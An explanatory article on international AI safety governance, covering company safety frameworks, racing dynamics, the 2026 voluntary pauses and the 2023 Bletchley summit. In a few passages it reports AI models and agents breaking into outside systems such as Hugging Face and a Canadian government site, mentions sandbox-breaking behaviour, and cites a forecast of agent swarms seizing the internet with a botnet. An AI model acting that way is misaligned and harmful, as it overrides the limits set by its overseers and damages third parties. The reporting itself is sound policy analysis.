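# Intergovernmental action on AI safety, from the 2023 Bletchley summit to the United Nations, and how far it can replace company self-governance

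## Company safety rules, international agreements and the work each must do

Intergovernmental action on AI safety is governments' joint attempt to reduce the risks of the most capable artificial intelligence systems. It took its present form in November 2023, when the United Kingdom hosted other governments and the leading AI companies at a summit at Bletchley Park, and the governments endorsed a statement of shared concern, the Bletchley Declaration. More summits followed, the United Nations set up a scientific panel and a dialogue among its members, and smaller groups of states began to work together. Over the same three years, AI companies wrote their own safety rules, which still make up most of the rules that constrain a model in practice. How far governments can take over this work from the companies depends on what it involves.

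The systems in question are usually called frontier AI. The UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper*, written for the Bletchley summit, defined frontier AI as general-purpose AI models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. The standard rises as the technology improves, so a model that was at the frontier in 2023 is far behind it now. Legislators need a more stable definition. According to Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models*, laws most often set a threshold based on compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do, and *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* discusses other elements that a legal definition could use, such as measured capabilities and the setting in which people use the model.

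Very few organisations can build such a model, because training one takes huge numbers of specialised chips, the electricity to run them and skilled staff. The UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* expected the work to fall to the few companies with those resources, and it has. Nearly all of them are in the United States and China. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American company Anthropic, puts the leading US companies a few months apart and Chinese models generally six to twelve months behind. Before anyone outside the company sees a new model, staff have chosen what to train it on, tested it, and decided which requests it should refuse and whether to sell it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that the danger depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)"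 to hold a model back when something looks wrong. So far, that decision has mostly been left to the developers.

### What a frontier safety framework contains

From here on, self-governance means safety rules that an AI company writes, applies and can change by itself. The main document is the frontier safety framework, in which a company publishes which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and sixteen companies promised to adopt such frameworks at a summit in Seoul the following year.

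Most frameworks follow the same plan. The company names the capabilities that worry it, usually help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and automating AI research. For each, it sets a threshold, the level of capability or risk at which it must apply specified safeguards or halt. It then describes the safeguards, which include security against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and restrictions on what users can get the model to do. It also names who decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, normally someone inside the company.

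METR compared the twelve frameworks then in existence in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve described safeguards for released models. Nine had capability thresholds, nine had conditions for holding back a release, and eight had conditions for halting development. All twelve also had a procedure for updating the framework, so every company could rewrite its own rules.

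The frameworks also differ in how their thresholds operate. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release. One that reaches Critical also needs them during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra was the first to reach Critical in cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI both set the threshold and determined that Astra had reached it.

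Anthropic describes its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose present version took effect in July of that year, as a voluntary framework. Its central table lists thresholds, what Anthropic plans to do at each, and what it thinks every frontier developer should do, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. One threshold concerns models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic's plan for these models includes classifiers (smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers), exemptions for trusted users, payments to outsiders who find ways round the safeguards, and security controls. A higher threshold covers models that could replace the scarce experts needed to design new weapons.

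Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, shows the rules in use. A system card is a company's report on a model's tests and safeguards. Fable and Mythos are the same model, with stricter restrictions on Fable and looser ones on Mythos. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model had passed the threshold for known weapons but not the one for new weapons, and released Fable with the same biological safeguards as its predecessor. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the next model's system card, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with most such decisions but objects to how Anthropic reaches them, because test scores rise from model to model and readers cannot tell what score would have triggered the next threshold.

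The threshold for automated AI research shows how much can depend on who decides whether it has been met. Anthropic counts it as met if, among other possibilities, the company observes or expects AI progress at twice the earlier pace and AI's own contribution to research could plausibly explain much of the increase. Doubling is a steep requirement. If compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, progress that year is a factor of 9. At double the pace, a year brings two normal years of progress, a factor of 9 × 9 = 81.

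In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November 2026, Anthropic said the model had not met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. The next day it amended the prospectus for its share offering to state that it had determined the threshold to be met, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, since the system card dealt with a single model and the prospectus with the direction of the company's research. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whose colleagues had spent months investigating the question with deep access to the company, wrote that the threshold already looked crossed to her (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Her opinion could not settle the question, because under the policy the threshold is met "if we determine" that it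 is, where "we" means Anthropic.

The company can also change the thresholds. Anthropic has issued nine versions of the policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026, and one of those revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. Some revision is sensible when the technology changes this fast, but a rule that a company can rewrite by itself constrains it less than one it needs someone else's consent to change.

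### Declarations, commitments, treaties and laws

Governments set out their expectations in several kinds of document, and news reports tend to call all of them "agreements". They differ in whom they bind, who checks compliance and what happens after a breach.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Nobody in law; governments endorse it politically | Nobody, unless the governments arrange a review | Criticism |
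| Voluntary commitment | The company or government that made the promise, by its word alone | Often the promisor itself, with journalists and researchers looking on | Damage to reputation, no legal penalty |
| Treaty | The states that ratify it | A body that the treaty creates, or the other parties by their own means | Protest, countermeasures by other states, sometimes a case before an international court |
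| National law | People and companies within the country's jurisdiction, often including foreign firms that sell there | Regulators and courts | Fines, court orders, in some cases criminal penalties |
| European Union law | For an EU regulation such as the AI Act, companies that sell in the member states, wherever they are based | The European Commission or national authorities | Fines and orders to correct or withdraw a product |

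A treaty binds states rather than the companies that build AI. If twenty governments ratified a treaty capping the size of training runs, the cap would not normally affect a developer in one of those countries until its parliament or government wrote the cap into domestic law and assigned someone to enforce it. An EU regulation, by contrast, applies in every member state without a further national statute.

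Law and self-governance also overlap, because a statute can make a company legally accountable for following its own safety rules while leaving it to write most of them. California's Senate Bill 53, which METR quotes, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework, including the thresholds they use to identify catastrophic capabilities. The EU's Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help show that they meet the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, is a little more specific about content. Signatories must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. Companies have begun to keep separate documents for these obligations. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for instance, covers risk tiers, the reporting of incidents to outside bodies and the allocation of responsibility inside the company.

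### The tasks of governing frontier AI

Whoever does it, and under whatever instrument, the governing of frontier AI comes down to six tasks:

1. Assess the risk: work out what harm frontier AI could do, how likely the harm is and how soon it might come. The UN's scientific panel attempted this for all governments in July 2026, in the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, and warned that governments which wait for conclusive evidence may find that the moment to act has passed.
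2. Set limits: decide which capabilities, uses or levels of risk call for safeguards or a halt. The thresholds in company frameworks are limits of this sort, and so is a statutory ban.
3. Test models: run experiments on a particular model to find out which side of a limit it falls on.
4. Verify compliance: check that a company or a state is doing what it undertook to do, for example that the promised safeguards are switched on, or that nobody is training a forbidden model in secret.
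5. Respond to incidents: establish what happened, contain the damage and warn others who may be exposed.
6. Compel a company to stop: order an end to a release or a training run, and make the order hold when the company disagrees.

Testing is easy to confuse with verification. A test can show that a model is able to help with a cyberattack without establishing whether the company has kept its promise to guard against that. Verification also requires someone to examine the company's conduct.

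Companies now do much of the first five tasks themselves. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold after disclosing that its models had broken into systems at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). OpenAI investigated itself, chose its own remedy and promised to revise its own framework.

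A company can choose to pause, but it cannot compel itself to do so. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It also postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January. Amodei presented the delay as a precaution, not a response to an incident. These decisions show considerable restraint, but Anthropic can reverse them whenever it chooses.

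Besides the six tasks, safeguards have to be engineered, and that work stays inside the company under any arrangement. It includes training the model to refuse dangerous requests, building the classifiers, watching for misuse and protecting the weights from theft. Mathur reports that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. The work needs daily access to the code and the model, and a great deal of adjustment. Anthropic admits in the September system card that Fable 5.1's classifiers block some harmless requests, because it chose a wide margin of safety while it tries to make them more accurate. A regulator could set a standard for how robust the classifiers must be, but the company would almost certainly still have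 to tune them.

### Substitutes and complements

For each of these tasks, a government body can be a substitute, which does the task in place of the company, or a complement, which supports or checks the company as it does the task. The same body can be a substitute for one task and a complement for another, so it makes little sense to ask in general whether governments are "replacing" self-governance.

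The UK's AI Security Institute is an AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced models and researches their risks. It examined the model underlying Claude Mythos 5.2 before Anthropic released it, as did METR and a third organisation, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The institute already had experience of such work, and the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* (2025) describes two years of government-led testing of leading models, in fields from cybersecurity to biology.

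The institute's testing was a complement to Anthropic's own. If Anthropic had dropped its tests and relied on the institute's results, the institute's testing would have been a substitute, but Anthropic would still have made every decision that followed. The institute could persuade Anthropic to strengthen a safeguard or wait a month, but it could not stop the release if Anthropic disagreed with its findings.

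To change that, a legislature would have to give some public body the power to refuse a release. Amodei has proposed a law that would do roughly this. Government agencies or licensed third parties would carry out mandatory tests, and regulators could block commercial releases, and even training and internal use, if they judged the risk unacceptable. The company would still test its models, engineer the safeguards and choose which models to put forward, but the regulator would make the final decision on release.

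## The case for limits agreed between states

The regulator Amodei proposes would have the final decision on releases, but only in one country. Advocates of agreements between states think this falls short because the harms of frontier AI cross borders and one country's law doesn't bind rivals abroad. They also argue that competition puts a developer that holds back at a disadvantage to rivals that don't, and that companies have a financial stake in release decisions but no public mandate to make them. They conclude that states setting limits together would do better than companies or single governments acting alone.

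The case depends on some of these reasons more than others. It could still rest on competition if there were no conflict of interest. But it fails if one country's law could be enough, or if joint action by states would work badly.

### Harms that cross borders

The incidents of 2026 were small in scale, but they suggest that a government could be attacked by another country's AI and not know whom to contact. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists break-ins at outside organisations by models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. In September, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) also tried to hack a Canadian government website. Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI, found tactics like those of OpenAI's agents but would not confidently attribute the attempts to OpenAI.

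None of this came near to a catastrophe, but Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, worries about what comes next. He fears that within six to twelve months, a swarm of agents as badly behaved as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That is one executive's forecast, and the timing could easily be wrong. It is harder to dispute that such an attack would cross borders, since a botnet can include computers in any country. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* makes the same point about biological weapons, arguing that one designed with a model's help would threaten people whatever their government's alliances.

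A sceptic can accept all this and still see no need for a broad agreement. If nearly all frontier developers are in the United States and China, good laws in those two countries would protect everyone else. Other countries can also prepare their own defences.

This objection does reduce the number of states an agreement would have to bind. But the remaining governments would still have no assurance that the two will pass such laws, and no say in how much risk their own citizens should bear. The diplomats who chaired the UN's first global dialogue on AI wrote that "no single government, company or institution can govern AI alone", as quoted in the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). That seems right as a claim about who has an interest in the rules, but it doesn't follow that every government must sign before a limit can work.

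### The cost of holding back alone

The argument from competition is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose that two developers, A and B, work in different countries. Each can hold back until its safeguards are good enough for its model, or it can race. The payoffs below are illustrative and rank how good each outcome is for a developer, taking profit, influence and the risk of disaster together. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

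| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back too and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. Racing is better for A by 1 whatever B does, so in game theory it *dominates* holding back. B faces the same payoffs, so both race and each gets 1, although each would have got 3 if both had held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Even careful developers who understand the danger can end up in it, and exchanging promises wouldn't help, because each would gain by breaking its own.

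If an authority imposes a penalty of 2 on any developer that races, racing alone yields 4 − 2 = 2 and racing together yields 1 − 2 = −1.

| With a penalty of 2 for racing | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | −1, −1 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back and 2 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and −1 by racing. Holding back is now better for each developer whatever the other does, so both get 3 and neither incurs the penalty. Any penalty above 1 would have the same effect if it were reliably imposed. A penalty of 2 imposed on only half of offenders averages 1, which is too little to make holding back the better choice.

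Even without penalties, the developers could avoid a race. In the first table, which has no penalty, the payoff for racing alone might fall from 4 to 2 if both developers came to believe that the winner could lose control of what it had built.

| With less to gain from racing alone | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A's best choice now depends on what B does. A prefers to hold back if B does (3 against 2) and to race if B races (1 against 0). It is stable for both to hold back, but also for both to race, because in either case neither gains by switching alone. Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B holding back. Holding back is then worth 3*p* to A on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better when 3*p* is greater than 1 + *p*, that is, when *p* is above one half. Inspectors could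 therefore replace the penalty in this game if they convinced each developer that the other was probably holding back.

Much therefore depends on which game the developers are in. *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express describes a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that models a race between two players using four quantities: the gap between them, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control, and the uncertainty about whether there is a prize at all. Depending on the conditions, both players pause, both race, or both would rather pause but each fears that the other will take advantage, as in the last table. In the remaining case, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to catch up. The tables don't show this case because they treat the players as equals. According to the newspaper, the model resolves it if the laggard takes the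 danger more seriously, but not if its chips are cut off.

Amodei has a different objection to this bleak view of competition. In what he calls the "race to the top", good practices attract good staff. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and he writes that those companies soon become much more interested in the practice. If safety wins employees and customers, then holding back has some benefit even when rivals race, and the 0 in the table is too low.

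The argument for a "race to the top" is probably partly right, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks like Anthropic's within months of the first one. But Amodei himself calls the race to the bottom "very real", and he admits that a company influences others' standards most when it leads, and that leading also speeds up the whole field. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, concludes more harshly that Anthropic induces rivals to run both races at once, which isn't worth it if the safety standard at the "top" is still far too low. Recruits and customers can also reward only what they can see. They can read a published framework, but they would mostly experience a decision not to train a model for a year as a worse product.

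### What the companies did in 2026

Two sets of events in 2026 bear on whether competition really prevents restraint, and they point in different directions.

In February, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its pledge to pause if it couldn't keep risks acceptably low, giving competition as a main reason. If one developer paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, Anthropic wrote, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic expected to end up in this situation, which is the top right cell of the first table.

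Anthropic's old pledge, which critics often describe as unconditional, had an escape clause from the beginning, as Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In 2023 the clause covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor on the way to causing a global catastrophe. The second version of the policy widened it to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. Many readers nonetheless took the pledge as binding, and Anthropic didn't correct them. One reader, commenting on the LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that it would be odd for a promise to delay "if needed" to mean delaying only when other developers do too.

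Anthropic's old policy started from strict safeguards, which the company could relax if competitors lagged. The new one starts from more modest safeguards and promises stricter ones in certain circumstances. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all its closest competitors can make such a case, it will delay until it can do so too. These rules are sensible for someone playing the last of the three games, who will hold back if sufficiently sure that the others are doing so. They are of little use when the evidence about competitors is poor. In April, Anthropic added that it might pause in other cases too, but it did not promise to.

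The February revision is weaker evidence for the competition argument than it first appears. Anthropic said that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen", so it was acting on an expectation. When it announced the change, it also gave reasons other than competition, saying that its tests could no longer show clearly whether a model had passed a threshold, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that some of the safeguards it had envisaged might be beyond any single company. That last problem would affect even a company with no rivals. Security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers, for instance, was "currently not possible" according to the research organisation RAND, and would probably require help from national security agencies.

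Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic's old policy gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had passed a threshold, because passing would have triggered very expensive safeguards or even a pause. They were critical of the revised policy at first, but came to think it was better than keeping a promise that the company wouldn't have honoured.

The voluntary pauses are evidence on the other side, because they shouldn't have happened if racing really dominated companies' decisions. OpenAI suspended some training in the summer, then halted the rollout of its new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September when its own researchers voiced safety concerns. It also put off its stock market flotation for the year while it worked on safety, as The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI* reports. Anthropic held one frontier model back from full use by its own staff while it strengthened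 monitoring, and paused general releases because its misuse classifiers weren't good enough for more capable models. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei describing these as "costly delays".

Investors didn't obviously object when Anthropic announced in November that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. Its shares rose by about 7% at the opening of the market, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. But one morning's trading is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay. The shares had traded for less than two weeks, and some buyers may have been responding to weekend rumours that the company had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption.

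The pauses show that the tables oversimplify the choice. Companies can slow down partially, and the company in front can pause for a few weeks without losing its lead. Many of the pauses also followed a series of alarming incidents, which may have made racing alone look less attractive, as the change from 4 to 2 does in the example. The New Indian Express notes that the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed Amodei's September essay within 48 hours.

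But Anthropic does less on its own than it wants the law to require. Amodei proposes that developers be required to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic is trying out a voluntary wait of 14 days. Competition is the obvious reason for the difference, though there may also be practical reasons for starting small. This suggests that companies will accept short delays that they choose and can end at will. Anthropic, at least, has not committed to long ones while rivals are close behind and doing less.

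### Whose decision it is

Even if one careful company faced no competition and could take all the time it wanted, why should it decide how much risk everyone else runs? Karpf (2026) raises this question about Amodei in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* Karpf agrees that commercial incentives make the risks worse, but observes that Amodei is calling for a slower pace while running the company that is winning the race and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei may be sincere, but his company still profits from releases, and the people who would suffer from a bad decision didn't choose him and can't remove him.

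A catastrophe would ruin an AI company too, but the company can lose no more than it is worth, while the damage to others has no such limit. Even a well-run firm will therefore tend to accept more risk than the public would. Companies understand their models better than any ministry does, which is a reason to consult them but not to let them decide. Claire Melamed of the UN Foundation told the Hindustan Times that it is up to democratically elected governments to set priorities and legislate, with companies among those who advise on the trade-offs. That is an argument for public control in general, and a national parliament already has a mandate from its own voters. An agreement between states adds something only because voters in other countries also bear the risk.

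The companies and their staff make much of this argument themselves. In July 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", calling on governments to pace frontier AI development. Amodei's essay in September set out three steps. First, every frontier company would give outside evaluators access like an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments where the law is an obstacle. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step unilaterally.

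Anthropic had earlier asked for less. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, it had mostly supported transparency laws, arguing that the risks weren't yet clear enough for precise regulation. It changed its position after the model Claude Mythos Preview disrupted cybersecurity. OpenAI called for mandatory national rules in September. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed a "federal framework" of safety standards but said the company didn't need to wait for legislation before acting.

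Most of these requests are for national law, and Amodei puts the international part last in his plan. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic does ask countries to harmonise their rules, including the standard of evidence a company must meet, so that they don't undercut each other.

Such requests may serve the companies' own interests. The economist George Stigler argued half a century ago that industries, as a rule, acquire the regulation they live under. An expensive licensing system would be a nuisance to Anthropic but could keep a start-up out of the market. Amodei's wish for an exemption from competition law deserves particular skepticism, because firms that agree among themselves to slow down are behaving much like a cartel, whatever their motives.

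The Chinese state newspaper *China Daily* took the suspicion further, describing the appeals as a coordinated response to Chinese competition, meant to slow China's advance, win favourable policy at home and keep investors enthusiastic. It compared the proposed coordination to a club that drafts its membership rules before announcing the guest list. The newspaper has self-interested motives too, but Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* reports that it also called for China and the United States to cooperate on risks that neither can manage alone.

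A proposal can serve its author and still be good, so a better test of these appeals is who would bear the burden. They do fairly well on that test. The regulator that Amodei wants would have power over his own company as well as the others, and Anthropic's policy recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary burdens. A rule that stops the leading company from using its best model probably wouldn't help that company much. The exemption from competition law is more doubtful, but a government could make it unnecessary by setting the limits itself. That would also address the worry that companies will write rules to suit themselves.

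### How far one country's law reaches

The payoff table also shows that governments can face the same dilemma as the companies. Suppose A's government imposes the penalty of 2 and B's does not. A now holds back whatever B does, while B faces no penalty and still gains by racing. A ends up with 0 and B with 4, whereas without the law each would have had 1. Each government that foresees this result has a reason not to legislate, even though a penalty in both countries would have brought each developer 3.

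The best reply is ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, which questions whether the country that holds back would fall behind. It estimates that Chinese developers are about six or seven months behind American ones, and would be thirteen or fourteen months behind if they couldn't benefit from American work. The ways they benefit include distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one), using techniques that American companies have already shown to work, and getting the same specialised training data more cheaply.

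If that's right, slowing the leader also slows the follower. If American companies held back each new model for an extra six months, their Chinese rivals would have about six months' fewer new models to learn from, and the gap between them might hardly change. Limits on compute, or on the use of AI in AI research, would shrink the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could regulate without necessarily needing an agreement with China. In the table's terms, holding back alone would be worth more than 0 to the leader, and racing alone would be worth less than 4 to the follower.

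This is the most serious challenge to the case for international limits, and it partly succeeds, but only for the United States. A law in Britain or Brazil can set conditions for selling a model there, but it can't stop a training run in California. Delaying releases also leaves a company free to keep building more capable models and using them internally, which is why ChinaTalk doesn't count it as slowing the frontier at all. Competitors that are behind would also still catch up, so whatever an American law keeps off the market could appear some months later in a country without such a law. A national limit provides a delay, possibly a useful one, but doesn't settle what happens afterward.

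ChinaTalk's podcast discussion *ModelTalk* considers another domestic remedy, product liability. Courts would make a developer pay for the harm its model does, and the prospect of paying would work like the penalty in the table. This may be quite effective for moderate harms, but it isn't for the largest ones, because no developer could pay the damages and many of the victims would live outside the court's jurisdiction.

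A coalition of democracies, Amodei's second step, would reach further than one country could. The Toda Peace Institute objects that a catastrophic loss of control would harm members and non-members alike. The coalition would also leave out China, where the nearest foreign competitors are, so it would ease the rivalry between American companies but not the one between countries.

### Whether states would do better together

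Even if the arguments so far are right, states might do the job badly. The most common complaint is that they are slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello to another tree. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his conclusion that companies should set standards together while legislators work. Treaties take even longer. In *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie Harris, co-founder of the consultancy Gladstone AI, tells Shapira that a treaty is a "non-starter" because the US Senate would have to ratify it. He expects the American and Chinese presidents to strike a deal directly, after an AI incident has killed a great many people.

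Governments can act quickly when they don't need anyone else's agreement. In June 2026, Anthropic's models Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 abruptly went offline after a US government directive over cybersecurity concerns. Agreeing on a rule in advance takes years, which is a reason to start before a disaster. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues aren't certain that the benefits of pacing AI development outweigh the downsides, but they still want the United States to define the thresholds that would call for it, develop the technology to verify an agreement and keep diplomatic options open. They argue that without this preparation, pacing won't be an option when it is needed.

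Governments are also short of expertise. The *ModelTalk* panel puts the funding of CAISI, the American AI safety institute, at $10 million. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public, about 8,000 times as much. This weakness is serious, but it can be fixed by ordinary means, since legislatures can vote more money and several states can share one team of specialists. The British institute already tests frontier models before release, which suggests that a government can hire the experts if it wants to.

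The prospect that states will race each other is more troubling. President Trump has said that "whoever wins AI, wins". In May 2026, four months before Amodei called for a slower pace, Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argued that the United States and its allies must stay ahead of China. If governments value winning this much, moving the decision from companies to states only replaces one race with another. But states, unlike companies, can punish a developer at home, demand access for inspectors and retaliate against a partner that cheats. Rival companies might also be breaking the law if they agreed to slow down together. States are therefore better placed to escape the dilemma if they want to, but the payoff table doesn't show whether they do.

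If states do agree on limits, they may be stuck with a bad rule. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated AI research in April 2026 and again in July, and admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". A company can correct such a mistake quickly, but amending a treaty requires every party's consent. Negotiators could reduce the problem by fixing the aim in the treaty and letting a technical body update the measurements, but that body would then hold considerable power. An authority that can halt training runs for safety reasons can also use that power to favour a national champion or punish a critic. Fist and colleagues therefore want any intervention to target only activities that could do serious and irreversible harm, and to avoid creating a regulator that a few companies could use to concentrate power.

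How much these dangers matter depends on the limit. Amodei ranks possible agreements with China by difficulty. The easiest is a ban on a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Tests before release, perhaps through a global standards body, are harder, followed by a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves, and finally a full pause. A ban on weapons work needs little measurement and gives officials few new powers, but it also requires little of the companies, which have almost nothing to gain from selling such help and already try to block it. A speed limit would require them to give up something they badly want. Competition is therefore most likely to defeat voluntary restraint there, so an agreement between states would add the most, though it would also be far harder to define and police.

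## Bringing governments together at the 2023 Bletchley summit and after

Governments first met to discuss frontier AI at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister who called the meeting, wanted it to produce the first international statement on what the risks were. Six days beforehand, in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) argued that countries had no shared understanding of the risks and could not hope to work together without one. His aim was more basic than the limits that Amodei ranks, from a ban on weapons work to a full pause, none of which was on the agenda.

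Governments agreed on the Bletchley Declaration on the first day of the 2023 summit. They put off the harder question of what to require of AI developers, and three further summits haven't settled it.

### The organisers' choices

The British organisers focused the summit on two kinds of risk, which they set out in the UK Government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), their introduction to the event. One was misuse, such as a terrorist using a model to prepare a biological attack. The other was loss of control, in which an advanced system acts against human intentions. The organisers left misinformation, discrimination and the automation of jobs to bodies already working on them, such as the Council of Europe and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

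A new forum for frontier risk filled a gap. Michael Frank of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, notes in *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* that nine of the countries at Bletchley, including China, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria, belonged to none of the main groups then discussing AI, namely the G7, the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI. But the same gap weakens the organisers' reason for leaving out other harms. If those groups had too few members to deal with frontier risk, they also had too few to protect Kenyans or Indonesians from biased algorithms. UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, had a recommendation on AI ethics that reached many more countries, but it was non-binding.

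More than 100 organisations, including Amnesty International and the Trades Union Congress (TUC), told Sunak in an open letter that the summit was a "missed opportunity" (Cantwell-Corn, 2023, *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*). They objected to speculation about remote "existential risks" when employers were already using algorithms to fire people and lenders were using them to profile applicants by postcode. Kamala Harris, the American vice-president, made a similar point at the US embassy in London on the summit's first day, asking whether the threat isn't existential for an old man who loses his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm.

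The organisers didn't deny any of this. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, spoke at a series of public events held alongside the summit. In *Secretary of State speech to AI fringe*, she accepted that some risks were already doing harm while others might never materialise, and argued that the greatest risk was to do nothing. The participants later noted that governments can work on frontier risks and existing harms at the same time. They can, but ministers have limited time, and at a summit they spend most of it on the stated subject.

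Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, also distrusted the word "frontier". He called it an "undefinable moving-target term" that kept existing models out of regulation, as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*. The industry's own definition partly supported him. The Frontier Model Forum, which four AI companies founded in July 2023, counted only models that exceed the most advanced existing ones, which excluded every model already on sale. The British definition, which used the words "match or exceed", included the best models on the market but still excluded older ones, however much harm people could do with them.

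The guest list was also short. Matt Clifford, who led much of the planning, said the venue was small and the organisers wanted a tightly focused discussion, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023). About 150 people came in the end. The UK Government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists more than forty academic and civil society bodies and about forty companies and industry groups as confirmed guests. Those with places included the AI Now Institute and Mozilla, which both signed the open letter. But most of the academic and civil society bodies were universities, think tanks and research institutes, and none was a trade union.

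The organisers responded to complaints about this by pointing to four official events held before the summit, whose conclusions fed into the planning. Stephanie Hare, in RUSI's *Countdown to the AI Safety Summit*, didn't think these events could replace the expertise of unions, human rights groups and others who know the areas where AI already does harm. Most of the civil society organisations in London that week met separately at the British Library. The size of the venue is a weak explanation, since a meeting of 150 people could have included one or two unions.

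The companies had places at the summit because governments needed their cooperation. No law required developers to let British officials test a model before release, and Sunak argued that Britain was well placed to set up a testing institute because companies had already granted it "privileged access". The open letter pointed out that this arrangement also let the firms that build the systems help shape the rules for them. A government that depends on a company's goodwill to see its model is in a weak position to demand much else from it.

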